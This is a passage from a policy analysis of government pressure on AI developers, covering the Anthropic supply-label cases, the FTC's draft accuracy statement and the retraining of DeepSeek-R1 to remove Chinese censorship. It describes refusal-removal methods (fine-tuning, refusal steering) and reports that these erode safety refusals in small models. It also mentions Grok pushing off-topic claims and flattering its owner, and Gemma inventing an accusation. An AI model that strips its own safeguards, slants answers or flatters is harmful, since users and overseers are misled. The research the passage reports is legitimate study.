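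Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the definition requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic also pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

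The majority agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety as free speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute covers only deceptive, intentionally subversive acts because it lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

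CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words described different threats.

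### How both rulings can stand

The courts examined different decisions under different laws:

| | Judge Lin's case | D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713, from the 2018 Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
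| Other actions reviewed | Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement | None |
| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld |

A company that openly enforces a contract can, on the majority's reading, be a person who manipulates a product, even though it is not an adversary subverting a system. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. According to MLex (2026), the Pentagon had made the same distinction earlier in September, when it told the court that the two labels differed in legal authority, scope and process.

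The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Both courts considered Michael's reasons, but Judge Lin concluded that officials were punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington concluded that they were responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Officials could have had both motives, and Judge Lin also reviewed two angry public announcements that were not before the other court. Even so, the judges appear to have drawn different conclusions from much the same events.

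### Relying on a supplier

Apart from the insults, the Pentagon's argument was that a commander planning an operation has to know the software will work. If the supplier reserves the right to forbid some lawful uses, someone must decide in each case whether the use is forbidden, and the supplier may disagree with the commander. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Few armed forces would agree to make such calls during a battle.

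Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label that the company had no objection to that use. The America First Policy Institute supports the administration's position in the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

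The government's argument is weakest where it treats an inconvenient supplier as a dangerous one. According to evidence before Judge Lin that the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before it goes into use. Anthropic still controls the training, so the remaining danger is a hidden flaw in a future version, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings are opaque.

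The Pentagon could also have let the contract lapse. Its lawyers replied that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. Judge Lin noted that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to address subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, accepting that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely rather than slowly investigate every contractor's use of Claude.

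Neither of the disputed restrictions required Claude to hold or avoid an opinion. But the majority's reasoning could apply to a case about opinions, because the majority treats training a model to withhold a function as manipulation, whatever the motive. For example, a military office might want a model to write one-sided accounts of a war when the developer had trained it to decline. The court did not consider such a case, but its definition of "manipulate" would not rule it out. The Secretary would still have to show a risk to national security, and the developer would have a stronger free-speech argument than Anthropic had.

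Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 Act remains in force in the meantime.

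## The Federal Trade Commission's statement on accuracy and the free-speech objection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices false advertising, and its powers, unlike the purchasing rules, cover almost any company that sells a chatbot to Americans. On 1 July 2026 it released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). Under the draft, a company that secretly steers its model's answers towards an ideological aim may be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

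### The executive order behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to replace differing state AI laws with a single "minimally burdensome" national policy. Congress had declined to do this in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

The order therefore relied mainly on agencies. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and asked the communications regulator to consider a federal disclosure standard. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". It also called for a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws.

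The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months. Its commissioners then voted 2–0 to approve the draft and invited comments until 31 July. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. The law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues. Even a final version would create no new duty, and the FTC would have to sue a company and persuade a court of its reading of the law.

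### How steering becomes deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.

The FTC starts from the companies' advertising. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint objection by those two digital rights groups and a third, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), quotes some of the FTC's examples. xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC infers from such claims a promise that a system aims for the best answer its technology and resources allow.

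A company would break that promise if it deliberately made its model pursue an aim that users neither requested nor expected. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), ordinary errors don't count, but misleading customers about how often errors occur might. It also doesn't matter whether the company wanted to make money, shape public opinion or obey a state legislature.

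The FTC cites a figure from a Forbes column, that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers, to show that hidden steering has consequences. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces the citation.

A company can avoid liability by telling users about its aims. A line buried in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The FTC has not specified any wording, and Arnold & Porter ask whether it would be enough for a company to announce that its system follows anti-discrimination law.

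Moriarty, who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, emphasises that the legal argument covers statements about models, not their output. A company could therefore sell an openly left-wing or right-wing chatbot. The argument could also apply to a Chinese company that trained a chatbot to give Beijing's account of Tiananmen and then advertised it to Americans as accurate, since obeying a foreign regulator is presumably no better an excuse than obeying Colorado law.

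The implied promise is the most doubtful part of the argument. In a case about the tractor maker International Harvester, FTC staff argued that merely offering a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to call a seller's silence deceptive on that basis, because the idea would have had almost no limits. For language models, the FTC can point to advertisements, but xAI and Anthropic promise different things, and the FTC cites no survey of what users take either promise to mean.

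### The dispute over Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that might cause hidden steering is Colorado's AI Act. The original version required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including "disparate impact", where a system unintentionally affects one group worse than another. xAI sued to overturn the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law itself forced developers to discriminate, and three days later a federal court temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing it.

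In May Colorado replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems must notify the people affected. In lawsuits under existing discrimination law, the new law divides fault between the developer and the business that used the system. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

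The FTC believes the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts who will repay a loan, and its most accurate predictions lead the bank to approve 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. A developer worried about liability might adjust the scores to narrow the gap. If the developer kept advertising the most accurate predictions available, the bank would be paying for accuracy it did not get.

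The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate (*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*). Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that was biased against women. A tool that marks women down because past recruiters did so misjudges who can do the job, so correcting the bias makes it more accurate. Whether an adjustment improves or reduces accuracy depends on the system, and the FTC has not shown that Colorado's law generally requires adjustments that reduce it.

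Even if it sometimes did, preemption would not follow. Federal law implicitly overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Here a company can obey both by adjusting the scores for Colorado and telling its customers, since disclosure is the FTC's own remedy. The FTC therefore has to rely on obstruction. The one case it cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, concerned natural gas, an industry that Congress had put under a federal agency's comprehensive control, whereas Section 5 is a general ban on deceiving people.

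Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might reply that such laws push developers into changes they would find hard to disclose fully. That difficulty is a reason to write clearer disclosure rules, and a court would probably want evidence of an actual conflict before striking down a state law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2010 case in which the Federal Communications Commission had tried to enforce its policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order because a policy statement gives an agency no new powers.

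Colorado's law also has little to do with what a chatbot says about politics. It excludes systems not intended for the kinds of decisions it covers, so it would not affect an ordinary chatbot's account of slavery or an election.

### The case for the statement

The best argument for the FTC's approach is that users cannot detect steering. A user sees one answer at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Even the Oversight Board, with thousands of replies to compare, could not establish why models refused to criticise some governments more than others. Customers who never learn of a slant will not switch products because of it, so competition cannot correct it.

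The FTC can order companies to hand over information. In September 2025 it required seven chatbot companies to report on child safety, and it could use the same power to ask for a system prompt or training instructions. Its staff have dealt with a similar problem since 2002 by telling search engines to label paid results clearly, without dictating which pages they favour. People would otherwise assume that the engine had ranked the paid results on merit.

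A state can also impose a slant on people who cannot vote for its legislature. The free-market R Street Institute notes in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that developers cannot easily maintain fifty versions of a model. The strictest large state may therefore set the rules for everyone. If California required chatbots to describe a disputed question in a certain way, users in Texas might get the same answer without knowing that California law had shaped it. A federal duty to disclose would at least make the change visible to them.

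### Who would decide what is accurate

R Street agrees with the FTC about state laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency and wants Congress to set a national framework. The libertarian Cato Institute similarly warns that the FTC's reading of Section 5 could make the agency an arbiter of truth well beyond AI. Digital rights campaigners have made similar criticisms.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that no unaltered model exists for the FTC to use as a standard, because post-training always depends on people's preferences. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that readers expect the truth, then order any paper it considered ideological to change its editing or carry a permanent warning.

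The FTC has refused to police this kind of claim before. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, also note that the FTC has pursued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods but never over bias, even though the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" in 1922. They argue that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity".

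This answers Moriarty's distinction between claims about models and statements by them, but only for vague claims. If a company advertised that its system prompt contained no political instructions, an investigator could check by reading the prompt. To check a claim that a model is "accurate" about immigration or race, the investigator would have to decide what the accurate answer is. The FTC's theory relies mostly on vague claims like this, even though the agency concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

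The form of the disclosure matters for the same reason. Courts generally let the government require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A system prompt or a list of training sources might qualify, and the three digital rights groups support exploring such requirements. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants wanted at least some openness about system prompts. The FTC's notice would make a company describe its own values as a departure from accuracy, which is much closer to making it profess a belief.

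Critics also doubt that the FTC would apply the rule evenly. The FTC's examples of distortion are "equity" and correcting historical injustices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the agency took no action when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, or when it lavished praise on Elon Musk. Both episodes came before the draft, so they are limited evidence of how the FTC would enforce it. But the FTC's leaders answer to a president who still disputes the result of the 2020 election, and a later administration could use the same power against models whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked.

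In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the draft identifies neither a false advertisement nor a deceived consumer. A real case would let a court examine what a company promised and what it did. Without one, developers have to guess, and a cautious company might change its model to avoid an investigation that would be expensive even if it won.

### Missouri's letter about Donald Trump

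Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, had tried a similar theory a year earlier. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test by a conservative website. The site had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law, asked for internal records about how they selected or suppressed content, and said they might lose their legal immunity for content other people post. He wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot had declined to rank anyone.

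If a company had secretly instructed its model to rank Trump last while advertising it as neutral, Bailey would have had a reasonable complaint, and internal records would be the way to prove it. But his evidence was the ranking itself, which is an opinion, and several models could produce the same ranking because they were trained on similar text. Bailey also seems unlikely to have sent the letter if the chatbots had ranked Joe Biden last. The easiest way for a company to satisfy him would have been to make its model's answers more favorable to the president or stop it from ranking presidents at all.

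### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google makes for software developers. On 30 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Gemma had made up a rape allegation against her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, it described an allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign and supplied links that did not support it. Nobody had made such an accusation, and the campaign was in 1998.

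Anyone, whatever their politics, would object to a false accusation of rape, which can destroy a reputation. Defamation law exists to deal with such statements, but it does not yet work well for chatbots. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned its users about errors. As a public figure, Blackburn would also have to prove that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is difficult when a program wrote it.

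She told Google to shut Gemma down "until you can control it" and described the answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Every language model sometimes invents facts, so that standard would justify shutting down any of them. She could have made a narrower request, such as asking Google to correct the answer, stop Gemma from making criminal allegations about named people, or keep the general public from using a tool meant for developers.

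Google chose something close to the last of these. Within days it removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model, but kept it available to developers through other channels. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. The timing does not prove that the senator's letter caused the removal, because Google had another reason to act: the activist Robby Starbuck was already suing it over false statements by its models. Copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded still worked, and presumably still produced false statements.

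Blackburn had raised the matter the day before at a Senate hearing about officials who pressure technology companies to censor Americans.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. The Supreme Court has long applied it to informal pressure as well as to laws. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Court held that its notices amounted to censorship because distributors understandably treated them as threats.

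In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not use their power over a company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's wording and regulatory authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

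Bailey's letter looks more like coercion than Blackburn's by those criteria. He could investigate and sue the companies, and he mentioned legal consequences. A single senator can summon executives and propose laws but cannot fine anyone, so Blackburn's demand is easier to defend as persuasion. Still, a company with business before Congress might not feel free to ignore it.

These cases help a company or speaker that can identify the threat and is willing to go to court, but many companies would rather change an answer quietly. Even a successful lawsuit may bring no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo herself because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

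Users have even less protection. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri and other plaintiffs blamed federal pressure for the removal of social media posts. The Court ruled that they lacked standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible and likely to cause further harm. A chatbot user would find this even harder to prove, because no one tells users what the model would otherwise have answered.

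Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026 to let people sue federal officials who coerce AI companies into adding, changing or removing generated speech. It would not have applied to Bailey because he was a state official.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed from other people's posts, and that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The FTC's critics rely heavily on that passage.

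A chatbot's developer also makes choices about what to include, but it does not choose each sentence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a person has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners merely tell an AI system to remove "hateful" content and leave the definition to the system. The argument for protection is probably strongest for a system prompt that someone wrote to express a view, and weakest for a sentence that nobody at the company intended or foresaw.

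Editorial freedom protects a company even from lawsuits by its own users. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), democracy activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their writings out of its American results, allegedly at Beijing's direction. The court dismissed the case because Baidu's results were protected speech. A company that trains a chatbot to avoid discussing Tiananmen could make the same argument, so Americans can't use their constitutional right to free speech to force the chatbot to answer.

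Courts have not settled whether a model's words count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, though she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The Anthropic rulings of 2026 did not resolve the question because they concerned the company's criticism and its contract terms, not Claude's answers.

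Fully protecting model outputs as speech and leaving them unprotected both have drawbacks. Full protection may make it harder for injured users to sue, and companies will challenge safety rules as censorship. But courts already allow lawsuits over defamation and fraud without giving officials control of opinion, and they could treat dangerous chatbot advice similarly. If outputs have no protection, a legislature could more easily order every chatbot to praise the governor.

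In that event, users could still rely on their own right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

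## Removing Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's downloadable model

American free-speech law can't make a Chinese chatbot discuss Tiananmen, but anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can retrain it to do so. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released about a month earlier. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Much stronger models have since replaced R1, but the case is still useful because several outside groups checked Perplexity's work and disagreed about how well it had succeeded.

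### What was wrong with R1's answers

R1's restrictions worsened its answers to some fairly ordinary questions. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, a Microsoft announcement (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), reproduces R1's reply to a request for the pros and cons of population control. R1 praised the Chinese government's population policies and their contribution to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", but listed no pros or cons.

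China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) describes R1's answer to a question in Chinese about how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. R1 did not refuse the question, but its answer emphasized how quickly the government had sent help and how deeply it mourned the victims, much as Chinese media had done in 2008.

The restrictions also made R1 less useful to businesses. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. Perplexity sells answers to questions like this. According to eWeek, the company wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning until it had dealt with the bias.

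### How Perplexity retrained it

Experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Perplexity then built a program to recognise those topics in several languages. It used the program to select 40,000 prompts and discarded any that contained personal information. For each prompt, it prepared a factual answer with reasoning in R1's usual style, then trained R1 on the prompts and answers.

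Perplexity said good answers were hard to find and has not disclosed where it got them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Outsiders therefore can't check the 40,000 answers for bias. Whoever supplied them decided what counted as factual about Taiwan or Tibet, and users of R1 1776 have to trust Perplexity's judgement instead of the Chinese regulator's.

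Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 questions, and people and AI models judged the answers. They rated every answer from R1 1776 as uncensored, whereas the original R1 censored about 85%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5% and GPT-4o none. On three general tests of language and mathematics, R1 and R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of each other. On the AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of less than one problem in a set of 30. Perplexity's *R1 1776* concludes that the retraining did not affect the model's core reasoning.

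The 85% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Microsoft's results imply that R1 answered about 45% of a different set of sensitive prompts, three times the share in Perplexity's test. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, differ even more. V3 censored about 73% of Perplexity's questions, but when Naseh and colleagues gave it the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, it censored only about 13%. Perplexity's questions also covered frequently censored topics, probably including many that Perplexity had used in training, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how a model handles other topics.

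### What other testers found

Microsoft collected 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocked, and Perplexity's R1 1776 answered 99.1% of them. Microsoft was about to release a competing version of R1 and had no reason to exaggerate Perplexity's results, so this is good evidence that Perplexity had removed most of the refusals. Hassan and colleagues rated the quality of the answers less highly, because many seemed to follow a template and did not quite address the question.

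Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the technical description of that competing version, also reports that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a Chinese-language math test. Perplexity could easily have missed this because the four general tests it reported are in English.

China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (4 March 2025) tested the free version of R1 1776 on Perplexity's website. The model's English answers on most disputed subjects had more nuance than R1's, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and dismissed reports of abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations by hostile foreign forces. The article gives examples rather than counts, so it does not establish how common such answers were. Microsoft's 99.1% does not contradict these findings, since a model that recites the government's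 position has still responded.

The website may also have been running a different version from the one Perplexity had tested. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that many refusals returned when the weights were rounded to 8 bits, and Perplexity's public service used the rounded weights. This is plausibly because retraining changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can undo many of the changes. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April, a month after the China Media Project's article. But rounding cannot easily explain the gap between languages, because it also brought back refusals in English. The retraining itself probably worked less well in Chinese.

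Perplexity had evaluated the unrounded model with a fixed set of questions. The researchers who discovered the problem instead used a program that searches for forbidden topics by itself. They first tried it on Tulu 3, whose developers have published its safety training data, and it recovered more than 80% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse. Asking Tulu 3 what it refused worked nearly as well. With R1, however, asking directly revealed none of the politically sensitive Chinese topics, while the program found many.

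### Attempts on newer models

Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. Its developers trained it on about 350,000 examples on blocked topics, almost nine times as many as Perplexity used, and it answered 99.3% of Microsoft's test prompts. Lin describes another group that removed the parts of R1 most closely associated with censorship and reported that the model kept most of its general ability.

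Later researchers looked for ways to avoid retraining. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) altered the behavior of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as they ran. The largest model refused 92% of 340 questions about Chinese politics before the change and 24% after it. The researchers had considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target, because some of the questions could encourage insurrection or acts with severe legal penalties. They did not check whether the new answers were true.

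Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed political restrictions from four small models and had people check the answers. Three of the models never confused one historical event with another, but their combined number of fully accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. That is a smaller improvement than the abstract's phrase "accurate factual output" suggests.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but often gave false answers. In 39% of its answers it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in another 20% it gave the wrong date. Only 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank suggests that this model stores its political restrictions and its knowledge of the events so closely together that removing the restrictions damages the knowledge. A refusal would have been better for users because it at least shows that something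 is missing.

Newer models may have few refusals left to remove. Frank asked four small Qwen models of different generations and sizes the same 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four, and the two models from February 2026 refused none. An AI judge scored the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government propaganda). The average was 4.83 for the 2025 model and 5 for both newer ones, while answers about comparable Western events scored about 1. The judge is not very reliable, since AI judges in the same study agreed with a person only a little over half the time on a similar task. Still, removing refusals from such a model would achieve nothing. Someone would have to supply new answers, as Perplexity did, and defend their choice of answers.

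Some Chinese models need much less work to uncensor. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B answered 88% of the sensitive questions accurately in Chinese, refused 12%, and never repeated the government's line.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

People who remove political censorship usually want the model to go on refusing to help with serious crimes. Whether they can have both depends partly on how the model represents the two kinds of request. García-Ferrero and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal before and after their change, using the questions about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests:

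| Qwen3-Next model | Political questions refused, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights | 92%, 24% | 99%, 99% |
| 4 billion weights, with visible reasoning | 81%, 35% | 98%, 78% |
| 4 billion weights, without it | 89%, 33% | 99%, 55% |

The largest model kept its safety refusals, while one of the small ones lost almost half of them. The researchers suggest that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, so it is harder to change one kind alone. The top row also gives the best of eight settings they tried on the large model. With the other seven, it refused between 81% and 92% of the harmful requests. Even with the best setting, the model's score on an engineering test fell from 77% to 68%.

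Frank compared the patterns of internal activity associated with political questions and with harmful requests. In four of five model families, the patterns were almost unrelated (cosine similarity near 0). In the fifth, GLM-4, the similarity was 0.93 for one set of political questions but only 0.16 for a broader set. This suggests that political censorship is usually separate from safety training inside a model. Removing the censorship can still weaken the safeguards, as it did in the small models in the table.

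A developer can also strengthen the safeguards while removing the censorship. Microsoft added 110,000 examples of safe behaviour to the training set for MAI-DS-R1, which produced less than half as much harmful content as either R1 or R1 1776 on a standard test of 320 requests. The evidence therefore does not support keeping political censorship for the sake of safety. But developers chose to preserve these safeguards, and anyone else with the weights can remove them.

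### What the holder of the weights gains

Perplexity did not need permission from DeepSeek or a Chinese official to alter R1. It released the altered model, R1 1776, under the MIT licence, which lets other people change and sell it too. The model's download page has listed 57,030 downloads in a month, 11 versions that other people had trained further and 12 that they had compressed. A court could order the page taken down but could not find every copy. For someone who fears that a government will force a company to change its chatbot, the main attraction of open weights is that a copy on a private machine stays as it was.

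Whoever runs that copy can also use it without DeepSeek's knowledge. The company cannot read the prompts, add an output filter or cut off access. An organisation can retrain the model on its own documents or in a language DeepSeek neglected.

Governments can modify downloadable models too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that governments as well as companies can customise Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. García-Ferrero and colleagues also ran their method in reverse, raising a model's refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on other requests, and to 72% with a moderate effect. A ministry that wanted a national chatbot to avoid politics could start from a free model instead of pressuring a foreign company.

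The freedom is also less useful to people without expensive hardware. R1 has 671 billion weights. Perplexity published its version at two bytes per weight, so it takes up about 1.34 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Hosts round the weights to 8 bits because that halves the size, and for the same reason someone on a small budget is likely to end up with a compressed copy. Perplexity's test results do not necessarily apply to any of the 12 compressed versions.

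### What open weights leave to others

Most users rely on a company to host the model, and that company may have no interest in removing the slant. Nvidia offered R1 to businesses from January 2025 at $4,500 per chip per year. In the China Media Project's tests, Nvidia's version repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan and showed no sign of retraining. Nvidia says in its policy that it wants to "minimize" bias, but in its product information it describes trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and leaves it to customers to adapt the model.

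Hosts can also stop offering a corrected version while its weights remain available. OpenRouter connects users to many hosts, but according to its page *MAI DS R1*, none of them has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025. Anyone who still wants to use it has to find a host elsewhere or pay for machines to run it on.

Anyone who hosts an open-weight model must still obey local law. Microsoft warns operators that MAI-DS-R1's answers about Chinese government and history could conflict with local laws, and tells them to comply. A host in mainland China probably could not offer the model to the public under the approval rules, and a Turkish court could block a service that used it to insult the president. Open weights help most where the law already permits the model's answers, or where people can run the model privately.

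R1's training data remains secret, so outsiders can examine only the model's behavior, and they tend to find only the slants they look for. CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies, observes in *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* that earlier research mostly examined refusals, sentiment towards political leaders and the internal processes that spread political alignment. A model that slanted its descriptions of, say, Chinese loans to African railways slightly in China's favor could pass every test of that kind. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) excludes selective framing because it does not register as a refusal.

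Comparing the internal workings of two models without choosing a topic first can reveal unexpected slants. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used this method to find a pattern linked to Chinese government positions. A person still has to recognise what a pattern means, and the comparison requires access to the models' weights.

Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained its model Bespoke-Stratos-32B on R1's output, and the new model reproduced R1's slant. When researchers from the China Media Project asked it about Taiwan, its answer included both a recommendation to keep an open mind and a firm assertion that Taiwan belongs to China.

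Anyone who downloads the weights still depends on the original developer for the next model. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and the new version did not include Perplexity's changes. Researchers had to begin testing again. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes one such comparison, which used 50 sensitive questions in English, Chinese and, as a control, Finnish. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

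### How far behind the open models are

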